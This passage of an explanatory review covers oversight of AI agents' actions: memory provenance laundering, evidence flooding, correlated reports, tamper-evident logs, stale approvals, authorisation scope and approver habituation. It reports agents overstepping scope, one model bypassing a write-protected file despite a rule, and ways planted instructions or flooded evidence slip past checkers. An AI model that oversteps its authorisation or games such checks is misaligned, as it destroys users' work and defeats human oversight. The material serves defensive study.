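Losing a marker removes the warning from a claim. In what Bhadane and colleagues call narrative capture, a summary or recommendation also replaces the underlying facts. In their example, a program reads an application for commercial property insurance and records three exceptions to the insurer's guidelines. An agent condenses them into "one material issue" and recommends issuing the policy. The governor can detect the contradiction only if the three exceptions remain on file, because otherwise it has nothing to compare the agent's phrase with. Bhadane and colleagues' system therefore stores facts, agents' assertions and evaluators' judgements as separate types of record, and an assertion cannot change a fact.

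Long-term memory makes this kind of replacement routine, because some memory products rewrite what they store. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) tested two such products with a tentative, false statement about a person's access rights. Both rewrote it as a confident statement of fact every time, while a store that kept the original wording never did. In experiments that separated a claim's phrasing from its source, agents responded to the phrasing. Hedges such as "probably" and "rumor has it", which the rewriting removes, made the two Anthropic models in the test about as cautious as the word "unverified" did.

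*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) traces the same failure across two tasks. In the first, an agent reads a web page or an email, and its memory software rewrites part of the text as a user preference or a confirmed procedure and stores it. In the second, perhaps weeks later, the agent retrieves that memory and uses it to justify an action. If the original text was an instruction planted by an attacker, a filter for suspicious wording may miss it because the rewriting has removed that wording. The paper proposes that a memory should never carry more authority than the text it came from.

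### Borrowed authority

A refund request might quote the sentence "Refunds under £100 need no approval." That settles whether the refund needs approval if the sentence comes from the shop's policy, but not if it comes from a chat message, however official it sounds. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) calls the second case citation laundering, meaning policy-like text inside material that has no authority.

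Delegation can produce the same effect by accident. When a main agent in Claude Code delegates work to a subagent, its instruction appears where a user's message normally would. If the main agent decided on its own to delete the branches, and a check covers only the subagent, the instruction looks like an order from the user. Anthropic's classifier therefore checks the task when it is delegated, while the record still shows that an agent chose it. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything the subagent did and adds a warning to the results if something looks wrong. Tallam instead records the whole chain of delegation, so that a later check can trace an order back to whoever first gave it.

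Sometimes the user's message is real but authorises less than the agent's action. Anthropic reviewed dangerous actions that its classifier had let through and found that, in most cases, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly accepted the user's consent to something smaller. For instance, when a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the classifier treated the request as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

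An auditor may also accept an explanation in place of missing evidence. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes a test with 150 borderline cases in which one model defended a decision that lacked required evidence and another model audited it. The auditor often noticed the gap at once, but in 12 per cent of cases it then passed the decision after an explanation that contained no new evidence, usually turning its objection into a caveat. A reminder to stay independent reduced the figure to 4 per cent, and there were no false passes in the 25 cases where the first model could not reply.

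Some designs avoid this by hiding the agent's explanations from the governor. Strange Loop Canon instead suggests that an objection should stand until new evidence answers it or the auditor withdraws it with a reason. The essay concedes that this rule may be too strict, since a better analysis of the same facts can justify changing one's mind.

### Many reports, one source

A large amount of evidence can also make an unverified claim look verified. An agent that lacks the one approval it needs for a deletion may submit ten chat messages in which people discuss the deletion, which makes the request look well documented. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues call this evidence flooding. The problem is harder to spot when the reports are relevant and agree with one another, because agreement is nearly worthless unless the reports are independent.

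Suppose one in five branches on a server is merged, so that the odds for any given branch are 1 to 4. Three agents report that a particular branch is merged, and each report is four times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. If the agents checked independently, each report multiplies the odds by four:

1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1/4 × 64 = 16

The odds are now 16 to 1, a probability of about 94 per cent. But if all three agents took their answer from the same line of the same old file, the second and third reports add nothing:

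1/4 × 4 = 1

The probability is 50 per cent. The three reports may be worded identically in both cases. A governor that wrongly assumed the reports were independent would put the risk of deleting unmerged work at 6 per cent instead of 50.

Agents often use the same sources. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that agents that share a model family, document collection or tool may supply much less independent information than their number suggests. One agent can also use fake identities to pose as several people, as happened in the July 2026 incident.

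*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested whether models mistake copies of a claim for confirmation of it. Four models read news reports containing 80 false claims about people. The people were invented, so the models had little to go on except the reports. The table gives the share of false claims each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies and a note that they share one source | Three different wordings |
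|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The two small models accepted claims backed by copied reports, and the note about the shared source made no significant difference to either. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four, accepted none of the claims once it had the note. But it accepted every claim when the three reports differed in wording, and still accepted 36 per cent when a note identified them as rewrites of one story. This matters because agents usually paraphrase one another instead of copying.

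General advice to the model is a weak remedy. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that telling OLMo models to consider credibility and repetition reduced their bias towards repeated information, but not enough to restore their original ranking of sources.

Metales and colleagues did better by removing duplicates before they reached the model. Software that compares wording linked 92 per cent of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of 200 articles that a model had rewritten. They added a second test, which measures how many of the people, places and organisations named in a report are missing from an earlier, similar one. They then inserted false claims into 15,084 real articles and gave phi4 one report from each linked group. Its acceptance of the false claims fell from between 57 and 67 per cent to 9 per cent for copies, 14 per cent for rewrites and 34 per cent for rewrites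 with invented details. Its acceptance of true claims also fell, by 2.4 percentage points. Sources that coordinate a falsehood without copying each other remain an unsolved problem.

Counting each source only once can be too strict. Three agents that read the same log may each misread it in a different place, so their agreement rules out some mistakes. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* how many independent reports such agreement is equivalent to when each report is right 65 per cent of the time. Three agreeing reports count as three independent ones if their errors are unrelated. They count as about 1.7 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, about 1.3 if it is 0.6, and exactly one if the reports are perfect copies.

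They then instructed four models to count each source once. When the errors were unrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, and their estimates moved further from the correct probability. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse in that case, but it did better when the reports were copies. Operators who know how the reports depend on one another can choose the rule accordingly. Otherwise, they should probably count each source once, since undervaluing evidence causes a delay, while overvaluing it may lead to the loss of forty branches.

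*Grading the Narrators* (2026) takes its method from Islamic scholarship, which judges a reported saying partly by the chain of people who passed it on. The paper's system records such a chain for every claim and accepts a second report as corroboration only if the two chains are separate. The developers tested eight situations in which the system should reject the second report as corroboration, including a shared model family and a shared original source, and it did so in all eight.

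### Provenance that models cannot rewrite

Chains like these help only if they reach the governor intact. Hu recommends attaching the verification status to the specific claim as structured data, which the governor reads directly. For one of the forty branches, the record might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The branch "login-fix" is merged |
| Source | Merge status on the team's server |
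| Collected by | A separate evidence service |
| Time | 14:05 today |
| Status | Verified, for this branch only |

A structured format alone doesn't protect the record. Hu passed the same warning through two summarisers, once as prose and once as a field in JSON, a common format for labelled data. Llama-3.1-8B preserved every prose warning but only 10 per cent of the JSON ones. Qwen2.5-7B preserved at most 25 per cent of the prose warnings but at least 85 per cent of the JSON ones. The record therefore has to be passed along outside the models. A summary can include a reference number that the governor can use to find it.

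*Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar agent memory. It stores original passages, search cues and factual claims separately, and every claim must point to at least one passage that supports it. A model still writes the claims and can misstate a passage, but a governor can check each claim against its source. On BEAM-100K, a set of questions about very long conversations, the system scored 48.3, compared with 40.7 for the next best. On questions about resolving contradictions, it scored 32.3 against 20.6. These scores measure question answering, so it is unknown how much the design would improve decisions about actions.

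### Evidence from a separate broker

The governor can also refuse evidence from agents and have another program collect it. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) describes EvidenceNet, which uses this approach to decide whether a group of agents has successfully changed a computer network. A fixed contract lists the observations needed to establish success and specifies, for each one, the exact query, the router (a device that directs traffic) that must answer, and the result that counts. After the change, a program called a broker obtains the answers and records who asked, which router replied, the full output and the time. Nothing an agent writes can create or alter these records.

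A counter shows when evidence is out of date. Every successful configuration command raises it by one, which invalidates observations made under a lower number, so the broker must collect them again. This is often stricter than necessary, because a change to one router may not affect another, but it means nobody has to work out which changes matter. However, a change made through a bypass channel does not raise the counter, so old evidence would still look current.

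Zhang and colleagues replayed 45 sequences of commands from agents on small test networks. The network ended up as intended in 32 of them. EvidenceNet classified all 45 correctly. A comparison system that had only the commands and their immediate results accepted none of them, not even the 32 successes, because a router can accept a command without the whole network behaving as planned.

Another test used 27 sets of evidence that looked satisfactory but came from the wrong router, contained a substituted record or dated from before a fault. A check of the content alone accepted all 27. EvidenceNet rejected them and accepted all nine clean sets.

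A final test used four kinds of defect that EvidenceNet's rules did not cover, such as a monitoring summary presented as raw output from a device. Two models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, examined 24 defective sets three times each and accepted every one. A simple rule-based checker rejected all 24, but the researchers had written it specifically for these four defects. A rule is therefore the better detector when an operator can describe the defect precisely. The test does not show how to catch a defect that nobody has thought of.

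### Requirements that volume cannot satisfy

VeriWeave Govern, the rule-based governor that Mohsenzadegan and colleagues built, deals with flooding by asking for specific types of evidence. For a rule q and a proposed action x, its evidence test is:

G_q(x) = 1 if, for every required type η, E contains an accepted item of type η; otherwise G_q(x) = 0

Here E is the evidence submitted with the action. Suppose the rule for deleting a branch requires a merge record from the server and an approval from the team lead. An agent submits the merge record and ten chat messages. The result is 0 because the approval is missing, and more chat messages would not change it.

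An item must also score well enough to count as evidence. VeriWeave scores it on features such as the authority of its source, whether it is current, whether it has a trusted signature and whether other evidence contradicts it. A chat message that quotes the refund policy scores poorly on authority. The governor then applies its rules in a fixed order. It denies an action if any rule forbids it, sends the action to a person if evidence is missing or no rule matches, and otherwise allows it unless a rule requires human review.

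VeriWeave gave the correct answer in 98.9 per cent of 60,000 artificial cases, which included citation laundering, flooding, outdated documents and forged signatures, and it never allowed an action it should have stopped. Without the evidence test, it wrongly allowed the action in 28.7 per cent of all cases. But the answer key followed the same kind of evidence rules as the governor, so the high score mainly confirms that the software applies its rules correctly.

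A second test is more informative about the rules themselves. Two people independently judged 150 constructed cases based on EU and Austrian regulations and agreed on every one, with 80 to allow, 20 to review and 50 to deny. VeriWeave wrongly allowed none of the 70 that needed review or denial, though its true error rate could still be as high as about 4 per cent. It also sent 30 of the 80 acceptable actions to a person for review. Gemma 4 31B, a language model without VeriWeave's fixed rules, also wrongly allowed none, and it agreed with the two people in 97.3 per cent of cases, against 80 per cent for VeriWeave. Strict evidence rules may therefore take up a lot of reviewers' time.

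### Logs that reveal tampering

Good evidence is of little use to an auditor if someone can alter it afterwards. VeriWeave links its records with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing even one character of the text produces a different fingerprint. The formula is:

hᵢ = SHA256(hᵢ₋₁ ∥ Rᵢ)

Rᵢ is the new record, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, ∥ means joining the two, and SHA256 is a widely used hash function. For the deletion of one branch, the chain works as follows:

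1. At 14:05 the server lists the branch as merged. The system writes this down as record R₁, joins it to an agreed starting value and computes the fingerprint h₁.
2. At 14:06 the governor allows the deletion. The system writes R₂, joins it to h₁ and computes h₂.
3. At 14:07 the server deletes the branch. The system writes R₃, joins it to h₂ and computes h₃.
4. The system copies h₃ to a separate machine that neither the agent nor the log's administrator can change.
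5. Someone later edits R₁. An auditor recomputes the chain, gets a different h₁ and therefore a different h₂ and h₃, and finds that the result no longer matches the copy.

The fourth step is essential because anyone with full control of the log could otherwise edit R₁ and recompute every later fingerprint, and the altered chain would look consistent. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues therefore require either a protected copy of the latest fingerprint or a signature made with a secret key. Even then, the chain protects only records that someone wrote to the log.

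### A sound record can still be wrong

Suppose the record of the merge at 14:05 is authentic. It came from the right server, it was the required type, it was a minute old when the governor used it, and nobody has altered it since. But after the merge, a colleague added two days of new work to the same branch. The server still lists the branch as merged because the earlier merge did happen. Deleting the branch destroys the new work.

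The error here was in choosing what to check. Someone assumed that "merged" meant "safe to delete", so every check confirmed the first without establishing the second. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in EvidenceNet, which can accept an incomplete result if its contract omits a requirement or tests for it poorly.

The source can also be mistaken. Bhadane and colleagues point out that a program may misread the amount of a loss from a document, and their governor will then reach the same wrong decision every time it replays the case. A signature does not help, because it shows who issued a record and whether it was later changed, but not whether what the issuer reported is true.

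Zhang and colleagues suggest checking the most important facts through independent observations. Before deleting the branch, a governor could use a second program to compare the branch's contents with the main version, without consulting the merge status. That comparison would have found the two days of work.

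## Does an approval still hold when the action is carried out?

A governor can judge accurate evidence correctly and still allow the wrong action, because the action happens after the decision. The facts may change in between, so that the approver would no longer agree. Or the agent may do something the approver never agreed to, and the governor may accept the old approval for it. The approval is genuine in both cases, so confirming who gave it doesn't expose the problem.

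### Time of check to time of use

Programmers call the risk of acting on an outdated check "time of check to time of use". Suppose a program confirms that a user may write to a file and then opens the file. If someone swaps the file between the two steps, the program writes to a file it never checked. Bishop and Dilger analysed this problem in 1996. The usual fixes are to combine the check and the use into one indivisible step or to lock the file so that nobody can change it between them.

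*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) looked for the same gap in agents' work, using 66 office, banking and travel tasks that need at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, a later call relied on something that an earlier call had read and that could have changed since, such as a calendar entry. In one environment, the average gap between two such calls was 1.7 seconds, and merging the calls into one tool cut it to 0.07 seconds. With all the paper's repairs in place, the share of runs containing such a gap fell only from 12 to 8 per cent. The tests used GPT-4o, now an old model, and there is little newer evidence. A 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, found only two papers on the problem.

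Business approvals have much longer gaps, often hours or days, especially if requests wait in a queue. Locking doesn't work for that long. An insurer can't freeze a claim for a week, because it has to add new information about the damage to the file.

### A payout approved on old facts

Bhadane and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles insurance claims and may approve payouts below $5,000 without senior review. It approves one at $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200, which requires senior review. If the payment software only checks whether the claim has an approval, it will find the earlier one and pay the claim.

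Comparing the amount with the limit again just before payment would catch this case. Their property-insurance application, which has three recorded exceptions, is harder. A senior underwriter reviews the exceptions and approves the policy, and then an inspector reports a fourth. No amount has crossed a limit, and a rule requiring a senior underwriter's approval is still satisfied. The governor needs to detect that the approval came before the fourth exception.

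Some systems protect the request but not the facts around it. The design in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) stores the whole tool call when it asks for approval and later runs that exact call, so nobody can change the amount or the recipient while it waits. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code can deny an action if other software changed the action's input after the review. Neither measure would stop the payout, because the stored request is still the one that the agent approved.

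### The state-bound allowance

Bhadane and colleagues separate an approval, which records that someone decided something, from an allowance, which is permission to act now. An approval stays on file permanently, but an allowance lasts only as long as the facts behind it. For the payout, the process works as follows:

1. The governor evaluates the $4,800 payout and records every input it used, including the amount, the $5,000 limit, the agent's authority, the evidence and the version of the policy. It then issues an allowance tied to those inputs.
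2. The revised estimate enters the case log, to which the system can add events but from which it can't remove any. Because the amount was an input, the governor cancels the allowance. An unrelated event, such as a new telephone number for the customer, would leave it in place.
3. The governor decides again. At $7,200 the claim needs a senior reviewer, so the governor escalates it and the payment waits.
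4. The senior reviewer approves. The governor checks all the current requirements, not just the amount, and issues a new allowance.
5. Immediately before paying, the connector that holds the payment credentials asks whether the allowance is still current. The system admits no new event to the log between this check and the payment instruction.

Without the last rule, an estimate could arrive between the final check and the payment, which is the old file problem again. Databases have used a similar method since the 1980s, in which a transaction locks nothing but checks before it finishes that nobody has changed the data it read. One difference is that a cancelled allowance stays cancelled, so the governor would have to decide again even if a third estimate brought the loss back to $4,800.

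Cancelling the allowance after any change to the case is simpler, but it leads to unnecessary repeat decisions. Bhadane and colleagues tried this on five cases in which 10 to 20 irrelevant events followed each approval. It caused 74 repeat decisions, while cancelling only when a recorded input changed caused none. However, if the governor relied on a fact without recording it, a change to that fact does not cancel the allowance. Bhadane and colleagues therefore recommend tracking more of the case when it is unclear which facts a decision depended on.

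The allowance also depends on new information reaching the log, so a revised estimate that is still in an adjuster's inbox does not cancel anything. The governor also cannot recall a payment instruction that was valid when it was sent, even if the facts change before the bank completes the payment.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that it had added a small check of this type to auto mode. The classifier now receives the current state of the project's files before a command runs that could discard unsaved work.

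### What the 42-case replay measured

Bhadane and colleagues replayed their 42 scripted cases, 27 with a failure and 15 without, through this design and through a system that decides once and carries the permission forward. Later events invalidated 15 approvals.

| Result | Decides once | State-bound |
|---|---|---|
| Invalidated approvals identified, of 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Affected actions held before dispatch | 0 | 14 |
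| Affected actions compensated afterwards | 0 | 1 |
| Clean cases held unnecessarily, of 15 | 0 | 1 |
| Actions escalated to a person, of 43 | 5 | 14 |

The one action that needed compensation had gone out validly, and the facts changed before it took effect.

The comparison system scored zero because the researchers designed it never to re-check an approval. They acknowledge that a governor that ran its rules again at dispatch could catch many of the same changes, but they did not test one. They also wrote the cases, the rules and the expected answers, and the replay involved no live agent or payment system. Two of the four authors are affiliated with RunCtrl, a company in this business. The replay is therefore good evidence that the software follows its specification, but it does not show how often approvals go out of date in a real insurer's work, or how far this design would outperform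 a plain second check.

### Consent to something smaller

An approval can also fail when no facts have changed. Anthropic's classifier missed 17 per cent of the overeager actions in a March 2026 test, and in most of the misses that the company examined, it had treated consent to a smaller action as approval for a larger one. A user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't specified a method and might well refuse a force-push, which overwrites the shared history and can erase colleagues' work.

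The classifier may also mistake an earlier approval for standing permission. If a user allowed one force-push in the morning, it may treat another in the afternoon as already approved. Under its existing instructions, whatever the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions and found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

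The difficulty arises partly because users rarely state the limits of what they want. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files from a range of job tickets. Some of the files belong to a colleague, and the benchmark's answer key permits deleting only the user's own. The three agents proposed 143 actions outside the permitted scope, and 132 of them broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in the tool output.

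The researchers then added one sentence to each request, stating, for example, that the agent could delete only files in the development area that belonged to this user and this project. Each product's checker judged the same actions again.

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | Scope stated | Authorised actions blocked: original request | Scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
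| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which did not happen when stronger models were given the original requests. Codex's checker approved 77 of 84 out-of-scope actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict in the second stage of review, and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block.

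Giving a checker earlier tool outputs reduced misses only when the scope was also stated. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, so the checker has to read those outputs to learn whose job it is. Across ten model settings, stating the scope cut misses from 58 to 9 per cent, and adding the tool outputs cut them to 2 per cent.

Yang and colleagues took the added sentences from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct. Users' own sentences will often omit something. The benchmark also uses deliberately ambiguous requests, which probably makes the original miss rates higher than they would be in ordinary work.

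### Stating limits and enforcing them

Clear limits also change what agents propose. When the three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the scope stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of Claude Code runs that overstepped rose from 0 to 17.1 per cent when an explicit statement of consent was removed from otherwise identical requests.

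A written limit doesn't restrain every model, however. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, had a simulated user ask for a change that required editing a write-protected file. Three models got around the protection, or tried to, in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions each. After the researchers added a project rule against bypassing the protection, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped, but Kimi K3 still bypassed it or tried to in 13 sessions. In one, it acknowledged the rule as a hard constraint and then looked for a way around it.

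Checkers can also ignore limits. In one run with the scope stated, Codex's checker rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and medium-risk but approved 16 of them, usually because the harm seemed small or reversible. A governor should therefore treat missing authorisation as a reason to refuse or ask, however minor the action looks.

Software can enforce a limit more reliably if the approval has separate fields for it. For the developer who wanted old branches cleaned up, the approval might look like this:

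| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | Delete branches; no force-push |
| Target | The twelve listed branches on this laptop |
| Condition | Each is unchanged since the user saw the list |
| Expiry | 17:00 today, or when the task ends |
| Uses | One deletion per branch |

The expiry has two parts because a time limit alone is not enough. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a permission may not have expired by the time the task it served is finished.

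If the governor marks an approval as used only after the tool reports success, a lost reply leaves the approval valid and can lead to a second payment. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, marks the approval as used just before the call and includes a proof that each approval releases at most one call, even if the tool fails. A failed call therefore needs a new approval.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a narrow approval in a deployed product. When Codex's automatic reviewer denies an action, the user can override the denial, but only for that exact action and for one retry in the same context, which the reviewer checks again. Elsewhere, OpenAI lets users approve a type of action for a whole session, which reduces the number of prompts but covers later actions that the user hasn't seen.

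Even a command approved exactly as written can have effects that nobody approved. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an approved update that marks an invoice as paid and also sets off an automatic notification. The paper's system, EffectMatch, runs the update provisionally, compares all resulting changes with the approved ones and cancels everything if they differ. In 12 business tasks with deliberately inserted faults, it rejected all 117 incorrect results and accepted all 36 correct runs. This works only where the system can hold changes back before they become final, which many outside services don't allow.

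### The price in extra requests

Narrow, short-lived approvals mean more requests. In the 42-case replay, escalations to a person nearly tripled. Coding agents already generate many requests. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that 720 of every 10,000 actions in a sample from OpenAI would have interrupted a user under manual approval. Frequent requests also lead users to grant broad permissions, which are then easy to apply to actions the users didn't intend to approve.

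Adding another checker to avoid asking people can block many legitimate requests. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,215 access requests. The best model wrongly approved only one. Requiring a second model to agree prevented that error but blocked 171 legitimate requests.

Operators can further reduce approval requests by asking about decisions instead of calls. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) suggests that one approval can cover several calls that carry out the same decision, with a new request only when the agent tries to go beyond it. The developer can then approve the deletion of twelve branches at once. If each branch has its own condition, new work on one cancels permission to delete only that branch.

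Approving a range of amounts can help in the same way. In the clean case that Bhadane and colleagues' system held unnecessarily, the amount changed but stayed within the same authority limit. An approval for "up to $5,000 on this claim" would have covered a revision from $4,800 to $4,900, but not the $7,200 payment. However, the approver must be willing to accept any amount in the range, and a wider range gives the agent more discretion.

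## Why do human approvers stop reviewing?

Narrow approvals protect an operator only if approvers read the requests. When Anthropic tested this in 2026, most people approved a clearly dangerous command.

The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the prompt's text had changed.

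The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. Their refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, including 137 of the 143 that the testers refused and 800 that they approved. Neither the testers nor the classifier stopped the remaining 110.

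The testers had no files of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer working on a live database, but people who know they are being evaluated often take more care. Anthropic also sells the classifier and published the figures when it made auto mode the default. It does not say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random, so part of the decline may reflect differences between testers with long and short sessions. The 13.6 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands at work. Even if they caught three times as many, though, they would still approve most of them.

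### What an approval rate can show

In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that many of them click by reflex, but the approval rate alone can't establish that. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 per cent of requests, almost the same as the 100 per cent approved by someone who never reads a prompt.

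Two reviewers can have the same approval rate even if only one of them reads the requests. Suppose each receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous, and refuses 3,000, for an approval rate of 97 per cent. The first reads everything and refuses all 100 dangerous requests, along with 2,900 harmless ones that would have wasted time. The second refuses at random and catches about three of the dangerous ones.

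Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to say no. But the rejection rate doesn't measure how well they detect danger, because a user may reject a plan over a design choice or a forgotten requirement.

Developers' own accounts support the suspicion that they click "approve" by reflex. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Sixty-four per cent said they often approved at least one type of action, such as running a destructive command or reading a secret file, without close review. The figure was 61 per cent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Evidently, many developers who check code carefully still click through some permission prompts.

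Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not heard of one. Most of the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more freely. More security training alone is therefore unlikely to fix the problem.

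### Repetition

Habituation means responding less to something each time it recurs. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of research on computer warnings, describes an experiment in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) connects this habituation to weaker responses in the brain.

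In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent had become less careful over time, and 21 per cent approved by default. One interviewee said that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

Habituation also seems to affect people whose main task is reviewing. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent. Reviews also took 3.5 times as long to come back, which the paper attributes to longer queues rather than closer reading.

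*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up, makes it less likely that approval rose because reviewers had correctly learned that the agents' code was good. If the agents had simply improved, approval should have risen with the calendar date, but it hardly did. It rose instead with a reviewer's own experience. Approval of human-written code showed no clear trend over the same months. However, only 65 per cent of reviewers followed the pattern, and a higher approval rate does not show how many bad changes got through.

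### Rare dangers

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer also spend most of their time looking at harmless cases. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 100 test cases, half of them showing cancer, into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Cancers still made up about 1 per cent of all cases. The 14 radiologists missed 30 per cent of the test cancers. Six of them later read all 100 test cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12 per cent of the cancers. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, all six found the same seven.

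The laboratory also differed from the clinic in that no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Evans and colleagues point out that this should have made the radiologists less motivated in the laboratory, but they did better there. Earlier laboratory work by Wolfe and others found much the same effect. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, misses rose from 7 to 30 per cent when targets fell from half of the images to one in a hundred.

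One explanation is that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a find, which is usually sensible in everyday life. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout et al., 2026) instead attributes most misses to drifting attention. Either could affect an approver whose last 500 requests were all harmless.

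In the Anthropic study, testers who had already seen 50 prompts met one dangerous command, so less than 2 per cent of the prompts they saw were dangerous. The results cannot separate the effect of seeing many prompts from the effect of dangerous ones being rare, because these testers faced both.

### Reliable agents and unpractised people

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied a closely related problem with 36 people who completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a silent defect that the checks missed.

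Participants readily identified faulty code when the checks failed, but they often missed silent defects, which made no check fail. Many who missed them were highly confident. Some ran generic tests that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. An operator therefore can't conclude from a log full of clicks and scrolling that someone evaluated the work. A dangerous command is like a silent defect because nothing has failed when the approver has to decide.

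The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a slower process in her 1983 paper "Ironies of automation". Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to handle the unusual cases. But the routine work was also their practice, so without it they become less prepared for those cases. After letting an agent manage branches for a year, a developer who must judge whether a force-push is safe may no longer remember which colleagues work on that branch or how to recover their changes.

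There is less direct evidence that approvers of agents' actions lose skill than that they become habituated or miss rare targets. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) relies largely on research into other uses of automation and on developers' self-reports. For instance, one person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed felt that their coding skills were "getting rusty".

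### What the approver has to work with

Some approval prompts leave out information that even an alert, skilled reviewer would need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, including a few of those 80, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a prompt might name a setup script without showing what the script does.

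*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in current products show only a raw command on a single line. Approvers who need more information often have to rely on the agent's own explanation. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of what changed) were less likely to approve actions without scrutiny for four of the seven types of action. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that people check more when they have something concrete to check.

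Approvers also lack time. Prompts usually interrupt another task, which the approver wants to get back to. In the same survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce.

An approver may also lack the authority to refuse. Suppose the online shop asks a support worker to approve refunds and sets a target of 40 an hour. Each refusal goes to a manager, who wants a written reason. Approving takes a few seconds and refusing takes ten minutes, so the worker can meet the target only by approving almost every request. If a refund turns out to be fraudulent, the log shows the worker's name. The worker is blamed for a decision they had little control over, and the shop has a record of human review.

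Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing such targets, rewarding careful review and not assigning reviews to anyone who benefits from the approval. Reviewers also need a way to rule out a whole approach, and Salerno and colleagues suggest that software should distinguish this from refusing a single action. Otherwise an agent may respond to each refusal with a slightly different command until the user gives in.

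### Does the design of agents wear reviewers down?

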